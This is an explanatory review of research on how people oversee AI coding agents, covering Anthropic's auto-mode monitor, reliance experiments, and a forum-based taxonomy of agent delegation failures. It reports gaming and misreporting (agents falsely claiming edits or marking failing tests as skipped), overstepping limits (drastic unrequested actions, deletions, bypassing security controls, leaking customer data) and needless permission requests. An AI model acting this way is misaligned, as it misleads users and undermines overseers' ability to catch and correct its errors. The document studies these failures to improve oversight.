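The experiment used planted commands, so Anthropic also looked at real ones. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how much harm an action did and on how explicitly the user had asked for it. On the harm scale, 0 meant something fully reversible, 7 meant deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant leaking a company's entire source code.

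Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an unrequested action with a harm score of 7 or more, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if both modes were equally dangerous. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and 63 in each did serious harm and were flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto-mode sessions in total, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto-mode sessions could well attract more flags, because an agent that works for longer does more things that might look suspicious. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

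Users also chose their own mode at the time. Anyone who followed Anthropic's advice would have kept manual approval for production systems, where an action is most likely to score 7 or more, and that alone could make manual approval look worse. About half of command-line users also had rules that let some commands run without approval, so some of the harm in "manual" sessions may have come from actions that nobody saw.

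This comparison therefore adds only a little to the experiment, but it is some evidence that auto mode doesn't cause far more serious harm in practice than manual approval. Such harm would have been an important reason not to make auto mode the default.

### How far the experiment carries over

The testers had none of their own code at risk, which probably made them less careful than a developer with a live database, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic sells Claude Code and was announcing auto mode, which lets people leave Claude Code running for longer, so the company stood to benefit from this result. But it has also published figures that make auto mode look worse, including the 17% miss rate.

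The planted commands may also have been easier for the model to catch than those of an agent that oversteps while trying to be helpful. They replaced the agent's own commands, so they presumably didn't follow from the task, and the model compares each action with what the user asked for. An overstepping agent's commands fit the task much better.

Even so, real users would have to catch dangerous commands six and a half times as often as the testers did to match auto mode. Yan's participants didn't reach that level, even under very favourable conditions. So auto mode probably catches more than a typical user, though the gap is likely smaller than the test's 89% against 14%. The experiment is much weaker evidence about an expert who reads five commands before a change to a production system.

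A larger doubt is how users will behave once the check is in place. In the experiment, people let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116, about an eighth as many. If users responded by delegating enough extra work to produce eight times as many dangerous commands, the benefit would disappear. They might also stop making backups or reading the log because they assume auto mode would have caught anything serious.

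Anthropic's staff seem to trust auto mode a good deal. Willison quotes them as saying that almost everyone at the company uses it and that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". The second remark was about threats such as prompt injection, where the evidence is strong. In tests by the outside firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. Auto mode is less good at stopping an agent's honest mistakes, but a user who hears that remark could easily assume otherwise.

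### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) presents people who stop approving each action more favourably, whereas approving without reading has so far looked like a failure. The study analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and other agents that run on Anthropic's models.

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the period from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that new users seldom need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

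That fits what 17 developers told Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) in interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, and reviewed it afterwards. A developer who has confined the agent to a copy of the code and will read every change before release doesn't need to approve each command.

Anthropic argues that users give agents less freedom than the models can handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Between October and January, the length of the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at nearly five hours, though Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't directly comparable to how long an agent runs.

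The comparison is also based on a 50% success rate. Under Ord's constant-hazard formula, an agent with a five-hour horizon is 95% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 22 minutes, so users may have been less overcautious than the comparison suggests. Anthropic has better evidence from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

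The rise in interruptions is harder to interpret. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these caught errors, but many were ordinary steering. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Users who have switched off prompts also can't refuse a request, so they have to interrupt instead. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, so they may have been different from the start.

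Users can interrupt an agent more often and still oversee it less well. Suppose a new user interrupts 5 turns in 100, and the agent makes a serious mistake in 5. The user could be catching every mistake. If an experienced user interrupts 9 turns in 100 on harder work, where the agent makes a serious mistake in 20, the user misses at least 11.

### Checking without finding the error

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that directly counted the errors people caught. Each of 36 participants had six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed the supplied checks on two, and passed the checks despite a hidden defect on the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

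They found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). When they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They did more than the required checks in 65 of the 71 attempts, but often by rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. They produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 attempts, and in 5 of those they didn't realise what it meant.

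One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of this test, a person has to ask what could be wrong with the code, and a passing check gives them no reason to look for errors.

Participants seemed to become more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. One person in their earlier interviews similarly said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it".

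The tasks were short and artificial, and some participants said they would have checked more if more had been at stake. The defects also varied a lot in difficulty, with participants catching one 75% of the time and another 8% of the time.

People with more experience of agents were no better at finding defects, which is the result most relevant to the February study. Skill in Python did help. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The finding about experience gives some reason to doubt that using Claude Code for 750 sessions teaches people when to step in, although people may not be able to apply what they have learned about their own agent to a lab task with an unfamiliar one.

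### Earned trust or complacency

A user who stops approving each command may have learned that the agent is reliable, or may have stopped paying attention. Both look the same in a count of approvals. If the trust is earned, users would relax most on tasks where the agent rarely fails, and keep checking where a mistake would be serious. They would also become stricter when the agent gets worse, for example after an update. Complacent users would relax about equally everywhere and be slow to notice the change.

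How much a user does, such as how often they click or interrupt, is a poor guide to how carefully they are checking. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who found the hidden defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, probably because they were reading and thinking. They also took almost twice as long, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8.

Anthropic could combine its two studies to test whether users' trust is earned or complacent. With users' consent, it could use its existing method of replacing a prompt's text without running anything, this time in their own projects, at about their tenth and seven-hundredth sessions. For users who no longer see prompts, it could plant harmless but noticeable errors in the agent's work, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. If the same people still caught the serious errors after hundreds of sessions but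 let more of the trivial ones pass, their trust would be earned. If they also missed more of the serious ones, the shift to auto-approval would be complacency, however often they interrupted the agent.

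## What 163,487 forum posts show about failures users miss

To learn from an agent's failures, users have to notice and remember them. Mittal and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, published a study of both in October 2026. They started with 163,487 posts that 82,951 people wrote in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026, and looked for *delegation failures*, in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect.

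The researchers read posts, drew up a list of failure categories, and had a language model search for kinds of failure they had missed. The final taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups. The model then labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

| Group | Share of failures | What one user reported |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | The agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times |
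| Adherence failure | 26.8% | The user approved a plan, and the agent did something else |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reported updating 15 files, but one was unchanged |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | The user wanted only advice, but the agent started rewriting the text |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | The agent gave wrong answers with complete confidence |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The agent gave out customers' names and reservation times |
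| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | Told to make failing tests pass, the agent marked them to be skipped |

The largest category, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress. Users complained 276 times about agents that took consequential steps without asking, and 81 times about agents that asked when they should have just continued.

These figures are shares of complaints, and Mittal and colleagues don't present them as failure rates. People choose what to post, and a user whose agent uses up a day's allowance in half an hour has a good reason to complain. In a check against human labels, the model that labelled the posts was right about 95% of the failures it flagged but found only 66% of those that people found. Most posts in that check were ones it had already flagged, so it may have missed a larger share in the full collection.

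The communities were mostly about coding or running language models. Mittal and colleagues looked for others about research, writing and office work, but those had fewer than 100 members and were largely inactive. Wang and colleagues collected incidents from more kinds of use, but only incidents that drew public attention, which minor failures, such as an agent getting stuck in a loop for half an hour, rarely do.

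### Conduct rather than ability

Mittal and colleagues excluded cases where an agent was simply unable to do a task. A post saying that an agent couldn't fix a bug didn't count, but one saying that the agent had falsely reported fixing it did. Devin failed 14 tasks when Answer.AI tested it, and failure alone would not have been enough for most of them to count. The day Devin spent on an impossible deployment probably would have counted.

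The taxonomy therefore describes how agents conduct delegated work. An agent that failed at most tasks but promptly admitted it would produce few entries. Measurements such as time horizons are more useful for deciding which tasks to hand over, while MANDATE is better for deciding what to watch for afterwards.

Some serious errors may be missing from the forum posts because they look like inability and because users don't see them. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields of work. They asked for an edit and then for its reverse, which should restore the original. For example, a model would split a set of accounts by type of expense and then merge it again. After 20 requests, even the best models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Those models date from early 2026, so the rate is probably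 out of date. But the errors were few, severe and unmarked, so a user who skimmed the result could easily have missed them and had nothing to post about.

### What users remember

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who used agents often, nearly half of them software engineers. They first asked an open question about whether anything had gone wrong when an agent did a task for them. Participants then read descriptions of five categories, each with a short scenario based on Reddit posts. For each category, they said whether it had happened to them, how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate similar tasks again.

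Only 36 people described a specific delegation failure in answer to the open question, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Once people had read the scenarios, every category was familiar to at least one person from experience. For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery and apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

Mittal and colleagues ranked the failure categories by how often people recalled them unaided, and again by the share of people who recognised them in the scenarios. Spearman's ρ, which measures the correlation between two rankings, was −0.06. A value near 0 means that one ranking doesn't help predict the other, so how often people mentioned a type of failure was no guide to how many had experienced it. The ranking by number of Reddit posts was also nearly uncorrelated with the recognition ranking (ρ = 0.03).

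Poor memory explains only part of this result. The survey asked for one occasion, and people presumably chose a striking one. Even if 36 people had each named a category at random, they would have covered only about 18 of the 23 on average. With only 23 categories to rank, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.36. The result is still a good reason not to treat the first failure that comes to mind as typical.

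### Severe failures seem harder to notice

Participants also tended to think that more serious failures were harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the correlation between severity and ease of noticing (ρ) was −0.61. This means that if you picked two categories at random, the one rated more severe would also be rated harder to notice about seven times in ten.

On a five-point scale, bypassing security controls had an average severity of 4.2 and exposing information 4.1. Needless requests for permission averaged 1.9, and false claims about which tools were available to the agent averaged 1.8. The failures that people considered both severe and hard to catch included taking drastic steps without asking, giving too much power to other agents, and reporting work that the agent hadn't done.

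One likely reason is that concealment adds to the harm. A user who sees that a file is unchanged can ask again, but a user who believes a false report may send the file to a client. Part of the correlation may also come from who gave the ratings, because people who hadn't experienced a failure rated it more serious and harder to notice than people who had. Only 1 of the 14 people who rated exposure of information had experienced it, so those ratings come almost entirely from people imagining it. By comparison, 15 of the 17 people who rated an agent agreeing with them against the evidence had experienced that failure.

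Judging by the gap between experienced and inexperienced raters, this would account for only about half a point of severity between those two categories, while average severity varied by more than two points across the taxonomy. Each category also had only 14 to 17 raters. If their answers typically differed by about a point, each average is uncertain by half a point either way, so the order of neighbouring categories means little.

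More importantly, people judged how noticeable a failure would be, but nobody measured whether they noticed it. The scenarios also told them what had gone wrong, which probably made the failures seem easier to spot. Dissanayake and colleagues measured detection and found that participants caught visible failures far more readily than hidden defects. This doesn't show that severe failures are more likely to be hidden, because the experimenters chose which defects would pass the checks.

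### Why experience makes a failure seem less serious

People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious than people who hadn't but thought it could happen to them. They were also 0.9 points more willing to delegate similar tasks in future. These differences come from 187 ratings by people with experience of the failure and 114 by people who found it plausible. (In another 64, people thought it wouldn't happen in their work.)

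Perhaps they had learned how to deal with it, which would give them good reason to worry less. After an agent made unwanted changes, one participant inspected them, discarded everything and redid the repair by hand. The participant then began stating limits explicitly and reviewing every change before saving it, and rated the failure only "slightly serious".

Among people who had experienced a failure, the most common longer-term remedy was to change the agent's instructions (36%). People who were only imagining a failure were more likely to suggest changing its permissions. Mittal and colleagues call the experienced group more pragmatic. That seems generous, because neither Yue's instruction to OpenClaw nor the safety rules at PocketOS prevented a deletion. However, an instruction may be enough for an agent that apologises too much, and people with experience did turn to permissions more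 often when an agent had exceeded its authority.

Alternatively, they may have grown used to the risk. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies to AI companies an idea from research on the 1986 *Challenger* shuttle disaster. Each time an organisation breaks a safety norm without a disaster, the practice seems more normal, until people stop seeing it as a violation. The research concerns organisations under commercial and political pressure, so applying it to one person with a coding agent is an analogy. Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews with 12 regular users of AI suggest that individuals can become less careful in a similar way. One described checking the work at first, then becoming "mindless" once it seemed good. Another said that when busy they might not realise they had stopped paying attention.

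The survey can't show which explanation is right, partly because the two groups rated different events. People with experience rated their own most recent incident, while the others read a scenario and imagined it happening to them. Most of those recent incidents were probably minor. Suppose one in 50 failures of a certain kind is disastrous. Someone who has had ten such failures has an 82% chance of never having seen a disaster (0.98^10), and could honestly call that kind of failure mild without having learned a remedy or become careless. Mittal and colleagues cite research on risky choices that found a similar gap, in which people gave more weight to a risk they had read about than to one they knew from experience.

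The survey also recruited only frequent users. Anyone who gave up on agents after losing a database wouldn't have qualified, which makes people who have been through failures look more forgiving than they are. People can only report failures they noticed, so it isn't surprising that those who reported a type of failure rated it as easier to notice.

A better test would follow new users for several months and record each failure, what they changed afterwards and whether it happened again. If willingness to delegate recovered mainly among people whose changes worked, they would have learned from their failures. If it recovered just as much among people who changed nothing, those people would have got used to the risk or correctly decided it was small.

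### Experience as a biased sample

A user who judges an agent by the failures they remember is relying on a biased sample. Suppose an agent fails at 10 tasks in 100. Six failures are obvious and waste five minutes each, while four are hidden and waste three hours each. The user notices all six obvious failures and one hidden one, so they estimate a failure rate of 7%, fairly close to the true 10%. But they know of only three and a half of the twelve and a half hours wasted, so they underestimate the wasted time by almost three quarters.

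Memory can also make people trust an agent too little, for example if they vividly remember one deleted folder and forget hundreds of uneventful tasks. But failures that people never notice can only make an agent look better than it is, and if the severity ratings are right, these include many of the worst failures.

The failures users miss also matter for deciding what to study. Of the 17 people asked about agents that run without making progress, 11 had experienced it, yet Mittal and colleagues found very little research on it. Only one person had experienced exposure of information, which has an established research community. Across the whole taxonomy, the failures more people had experienced tended to have less research (ρ = −0.46). Mittal and colleagues rightly don't conclude that researchers should just study what users run into most, since few users would know if an agent had leaked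 their data.

Developers who rely on complaints to find failures also miss many of them. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model examine 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of those it classed as failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Some of these users may have noticed, because many people leave without complaining. In most of the conversations the user wrote only one message, so no objection to the answer could appear. Among longer conversations the figure was 50%, which is the better estimate, so a company counting complaints would miss about half of the failures. These were chatbot conversations, though, and someone whose agent has deleted a file has more reason to come back and complain.

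### What people say they would hand over

If people's impressions of agents are biased, their decisions about what to delegate may be too. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had experience with AI. It asked how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person answered for one task in each area.

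| Area | Would hand over all of it | Would hand over none of it |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 25.3% | – |
| Travel | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| Personal finance | 17.0% | 18.7% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 10.0% | 31.8% |
| All nine areas | 15.0% | 16.0% |

When people described how they wanted the AI to work, 66% asked for help or collaboration, 48% wanted it to carry out the task itself, and 26% wanted both. Wheeler and colleagues describe a preference for "bounded autonomy", where the agent does much of the work and a person keeps control of important decisions. One participant, for instance, wanted an agent to find an appointment but ask before confirming it. But only 8.8% of answers explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or override. The question didn't ask about this, so many people may have taken it for granted. Still, an agent that followed their descriptions literally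 would rarely stop to check.

People's trust in the AI was strongly associated with how much they wanted to hand over, with each extra point of trust linked to almost half a point more automation on five-point scales. People who had already used AI for the same task also wanted slightly more automation (0.16 points). That fits Mittal and colleagues' finding that people who have experienced failures are more willing to delegate, and it has the same weakness, because people who liked the results are more likely to have kept using AI. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once Wheeler and colleagues controlled for trust and other factors. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted somewhat less of it, and that worry is a sensible reason to keep a task even if an agent would do it perfectly.

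The two studies measured different things. Wheeler and colleagues asked people to suppose that the AI could do the whole task, so wanting to hand it over isn't over-delegation, but doing the same with an agent that makes mistakes they can't see would be. *Assistant or Actor?*, a 2026 study of students using an agent, found that they trusted it less with irreversible actions that other people would see, so users do give some thought to the consequences.

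They may give less weight to whether they could spot an error. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, 70% of the people who described how an AI should translate for them wanted it to do the translating itself, though the figure is rough because fewer than 60 people considered each task. Someone who needs a translation often can't read one of the two languages, so, like Lemkin with his code, they can't check the result.

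## The 248-person assistant experiment and how appropriate reliance is measured

An agent can show its user a plan before it starts, or ask for approval of each step as it goes. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving users in either way helps them judge when to trust an agent, and whether it gets more tasks done correctly. Neither way improved users' judgement, and the effect on success varied by task.

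The 248 participants each used an assistant running on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks in a simulation, so no real money moved. The assistant first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as a payment. About half the participants could edit the plan, while the rest had to accept it. Within each group, about half could approve, correct or replace every action, while for the others the assistant ran without stopping.

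Participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution. He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan the researchers rated 5 out of 5, or distrusted one they rated lower.

| Task | Original plan | Calibrated trust in plan, no involvement | Correct result, no involvement | Correct result, involvement in both stages |
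|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 21% | 78% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 10% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Return flight | Correct | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 22% |
| Average | | 51% | 54% | 56% |

Average calibration was 50% or 51% in all four groups. Half the plans were flawed, so someone who trusted every plan without reading any would score 50%, and most participants came close to doing that.

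Editing helped a few people repair the currency plan but made the correct plans slightly worse. When people could edit the alarm plan, which already worked, success fell from about 92% to 78%. Supervising the execution clearly helped only with the trip to Japan, where the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success there rose from about 5% to 23%, so most people who could have corrected the choice didn't. Involvement in both stages also took more mental effort and left people less confident.

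GPT-3.5-turbo is long out of date, and current models would probably plan these tasks better. The findings about people's judgement are more likely to last. But every task that people considered high-risk had a flawed plan and every low-risk task had a correct one, so the experiment can't show whether higher stakes make people more careful.

### Why a flawed plan can look fine

The currency task was to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The assistant's plan had one step for logging in and another called "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", which listed both trades in detail. The assistant could perform only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars, even though the plan looked complete. To spot the problem, participants had to remember from the tutorial how steps became actions, because no sentence in the plan was false. One participant reported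 leaving most of the plans alone because "they looked fine".

The result was easier to judge than the plan. Among people with no involvement, 11% distrusted the currency plan, but 48% distrusted the outcome once the assistant had finished, which with a real bank would have been after the first trade.

The measure of calibration also has a weakness, because it ignores whether a plan leads to the right result. The credit card plan lacked a step for looking up the full card number, so participants who trusted it counted as miscalibrated, even though the assistant got the right result 78% of the time without help. Trusting the plan for Japan counted as calibrated, but that plan led to the wrong result 94% of the time. He and colleagues also compared trust in the execution with the actual outcome, which avoids this problem. Participants judged the execution correctly about 65% of the time in every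 group, so the conclusion that involvement didn't improve calibration still holds.

Automated reviewers may have similar trouble. *Guardian Angels in the Wild* tested plans for safety-critical household tasks and found that language models agreed with people about easy plans but overrated hard ones.

### Measuring reliance on a single answer

Most measures of reliance come from simpler experiments, in which an AI suggests an answer and a person accepts or rejects it. Researchers can then report how often people accept wrong advice (overreliance) and reject correct advice (underreliance). Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that someone who accepts an answer may not be relying on the AI, because they may already have had the same answer in mind.

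They therefore have people answer first, then see the advice, then give a final answer. Only questions on which the first answer and the advice differ count, and they give two ratios, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the questions where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share on which the person switched to the right answer.
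- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the questions where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share on which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI's help.

| First answer | AI's advice | Questions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

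RAIR is 24/30, or 80%, and RSR is 4/10, or 40%. This person accepted 16 of 20 wrong pieces of advice, but in ten of those 16 cases the AI only confirmed a mistake the person had already made. The simpler measure includes those ten cases, so the result looks like severe overreliance.

Reporting both ratios matters because a change to the product can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which explanations slightly increased appropriate reliance overall, but people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations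 apparently made people follow the AI more without helping them tell when it was wrong.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two mistakes that these ratios still combine: following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and following it on the wrong questions, which is a failure of discrimination. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the question and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the one more likely to be right.

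In the example, the person and the AI disagreed on 40 questions. Suppose 30 of these were about history, where the AI was right on 27, and 10 were about sport, where it was right on 3. The ideal decision-maker can't know which individual answers are wrong, so they follow the AI on history and the person on sport. That gives 27 + 7 = 34 right answers, plus the 50 that both got right, for a total of 84.

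The person in the example followed the AI on 30 of the 40 disagreements, as often as the ideal decision-maker, but scored 78. All six lost points come from poor discrimination. Someone who followed the AI every time would score 80, and Guo and colleagues would attribute all four lost points to overreliance. The second person might only need to know how often the AI is wrong, but the first needs to know that it is weak on sport.

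Guo and colleagues measure these losses in points or money because some mistakes hardly matter. For example, if the person and the AI are equally likely to be right, it makes no difference whose judgment the person follows. Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, describes three main approaches and finds little research on whether they are valid across different kinds of work.

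### Choosing before there is an answer

None of these measures fits an agent well. When someone asks an agent to book a flight, they have no output yet to accept or reject. Having them book the flight first so researchers could compare the two results would defeat the purpose of delegating.

An agent can also make a mistake partway through a task and build on it. If it goes wrong at step 12 of 40, the consequences depend on whether the user checks at step 13 or at the end. Users can also choose how much to monitor, from reading the plan or sampling a few steps to opening only the final result. Recording their response as "accepted" or "rejected" doesn't capture when or how much they checked.

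Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied both kinds of choice in the same people. They ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. On "tossup" questions, any player, human or AI, could buzz in and answer, and a wrong answer shut out the whole team. Before a question, a team could mute an AI for the rest of the game. Leaving it on was a form of delegation, because the AI could then answer without anyone checking.

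On "bonus" questions, the team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then decided what to submit. Gor and colleagues call this adoption. They count 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 adoption decisions, but the 387 are responses to tossup questions, and teams muted an AI only about 150 times.

Teams were good at adoption. Their first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%, which was better than picking the best available AI for every question (78%). They gave up a correct answer for a wrong one less than 2% of the time, but this overstates how well they held on to correct answers, because at least one AI usually agreed with them. In the 62 cases where neither AI agreed with a team's correct answer, teams gave it up 13% of the time. When one AI shared a team's mistake and the other had the right answer, teams stuck with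 the mistake about six times in ten, although this happened only about 30 times.

Teams were much worse at timing their delegation. They muted an AI at the best moment only 9% of the time. In 73% of cases they did it too late, and in 18% too early, by almost ten questions on average in a game of 20. One team asked to mute an AI right after it answered a question about Christ with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence.

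Teams delegated better than the 9% suggests. Only someone who knew the future could have picked the best moment. Teams still gained 79% of the points that perfect muting would have earned them, so most of their timing errors lost them few points. This supports Guo and colleagues' case for measuring losses rather than counting errors.

Players also learned immediately whether an AI had answered correctly. Users of agents rarely get such quick feedback, so they would probably be worse than these teams at deciding when to stop delegating.

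### An expected-value benchmark

Since reliance is appropriate when it gives a better expected result than not relying, the same test can apply to a decision to delegate. Let *p* be the probability that the agent does the task correctly, *B* the benefit if it does, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches in time, *d* the probability that the user catches an error, and *c* the cost of monitoring. If a caught error brings neither benefit nor loss, the expected value of delegating is

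pB − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c

Delegating is appropriate if this is more than the value of doing the task oneself, after subtracting for the time it would take and the mistakes one would make.

The following figures are an illustration, not measurements. The benefit is 100 throughout, and the results are before the cost of monitoring.

| Situation | p | d | L | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive user | 0.97 | 0.1 | 5,000 | −38 |
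| Attentive user | 0.97 | 0.9 | 5,000 | +82 |
| Inattentive user, more reliable agent | 0.996 | 0.1 | 5,000 | +82 |
| Inattentive user, smaller loss | 0.97 | 0.1 | 500 | +84 |

The agent succeeds 97 times in 100 for both users, but it is a bad choice for the first and a good one for the second. Close monitoring adds 120 in value here, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Even then, not delegating may be better. If doing the task by hand costs 40 and always works, its net value is 60, so delegating is better for the attentive user only if monitoring costs less than 22.

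The formula also applies to partial monitoring. With these figures, raising the chance of catching an error by ten percentage points is worth 15, so adding checks is worthwhile only while each additional ten points costs less than that.

Estimating the inputs is the hard part. Time horizons give a rough idea of *p* for software tasks. Testers caught 14% of dangerous commands, which suggests that *d* can be much lower than users assume.

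A single value of *d* can also mislead. Suppose half of an agent's errors cost 100 each and the user catches 90% of them, while the other half cost 9,900 each and the user catches 10%. On average, the user catches half of all errors and an error costs 5,000, so the formula gives an expected loss of 2,500 per error. The true figure is 4,460, because the user misses most of the expensive errors. If severe failures are harder to notice, as Mittal and colleagues' participants thought, users should estimate *d* separately for the worst kind of error. A small company that one such loss could bankrupt should be even more cautious, because expected loss doesn't account for the risk of bankruptcy.

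Researchers could use this benchmark to measure over-delegation directly. They could let people decide which of 20 tasks to hand over and how closely to check the agent's work, then run the agent several times on copies of all 20, including those people kept. Comparing each person's choices with the best possible choices would show whether they delegated too much overall or picked the wrong tasks to delegate.

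### Cognitive surrender

Giving people a reason to check might raise *d*. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, reports on three experiments by Steven Shaw of the Wharton School and Gideon Nave. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's judgement as one's own, rather than using the AI like a calculator to support one's own reasoning.

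Participants solved seven logic puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers set up to answer certain puzzles correctly and others wrongly, with equal confidence. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got about 46% right. Those with access got 71% right when the chatbot was correct and 31% when it was wrong. People who opened the chat followed correct advice over 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it misled them.

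In the third experiment, with 450 people, half earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. This group rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other half. Because they got the money and the feedback together, it is unclear which one helped. Bahner and colleagues' training result suggests that the feedback did, but confirming this would require testing each separately.

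Surrender can be adaptive, as Shaw himself says. If the accuracy rates from the first experiment held regardless of the chatbot's reliability, access to it would improve people's scores as long as it was right more than about 38% of the time (0.38 × 71 + 0.62 × 31 is roughly 46). Surrender becomes dangerous when a rare error does far more harm than a correct answer does good, as in the illustration above, whereas a wrong answer to a puzzle does almost no harm.

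These experiments measure whether people consult the chatbot and whether they adopt its answers. The tendency to follow a confident answer probably carries over to an agent's plans and reports. The benefit of feedback carries over only where users learn quickly whether the agent was right. How carefully people check an answer for a 20-cent bonus is also a poor guide to how carefully they would check something that mattered to them.

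### Expertise and trust in work with an agent

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to delegation at work. The researchers watched 20 professionals at a technology company spend 30 minutes on a data-science task with a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The professionals had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using data that didn't record who had left. A company had used the same task in hiring.

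Given only the task description, the agent tended to make up a rule for who had left, based on certain variables, and then use the same variables to predict the result. The model would score 90% or more, but no one could learn anything about real departures from it. Fifteen participants trained a model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. None of those 11 participants, four of whom were experts, noticed it.

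Participants then reviewed another flawed analysis without AI. More than half caught most of the errors visible in the text, but almost nobody caught those that required comparing a claim with its evidence. The currency plan was similar in that it also read well, and its flaw became clear only when someone worked out what the plan would do.

People who delegated more finished more of the task but understood less of it. Those who understood their own work well had completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the rest. Two designers finished everything but couldn't answer any of the questions about what they had built. Experts understood more on average, but three of the eight scored zero. The half-hour limit probably made the trade-off between completion and understanding worse, since the original applicants had several days.

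Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no better.

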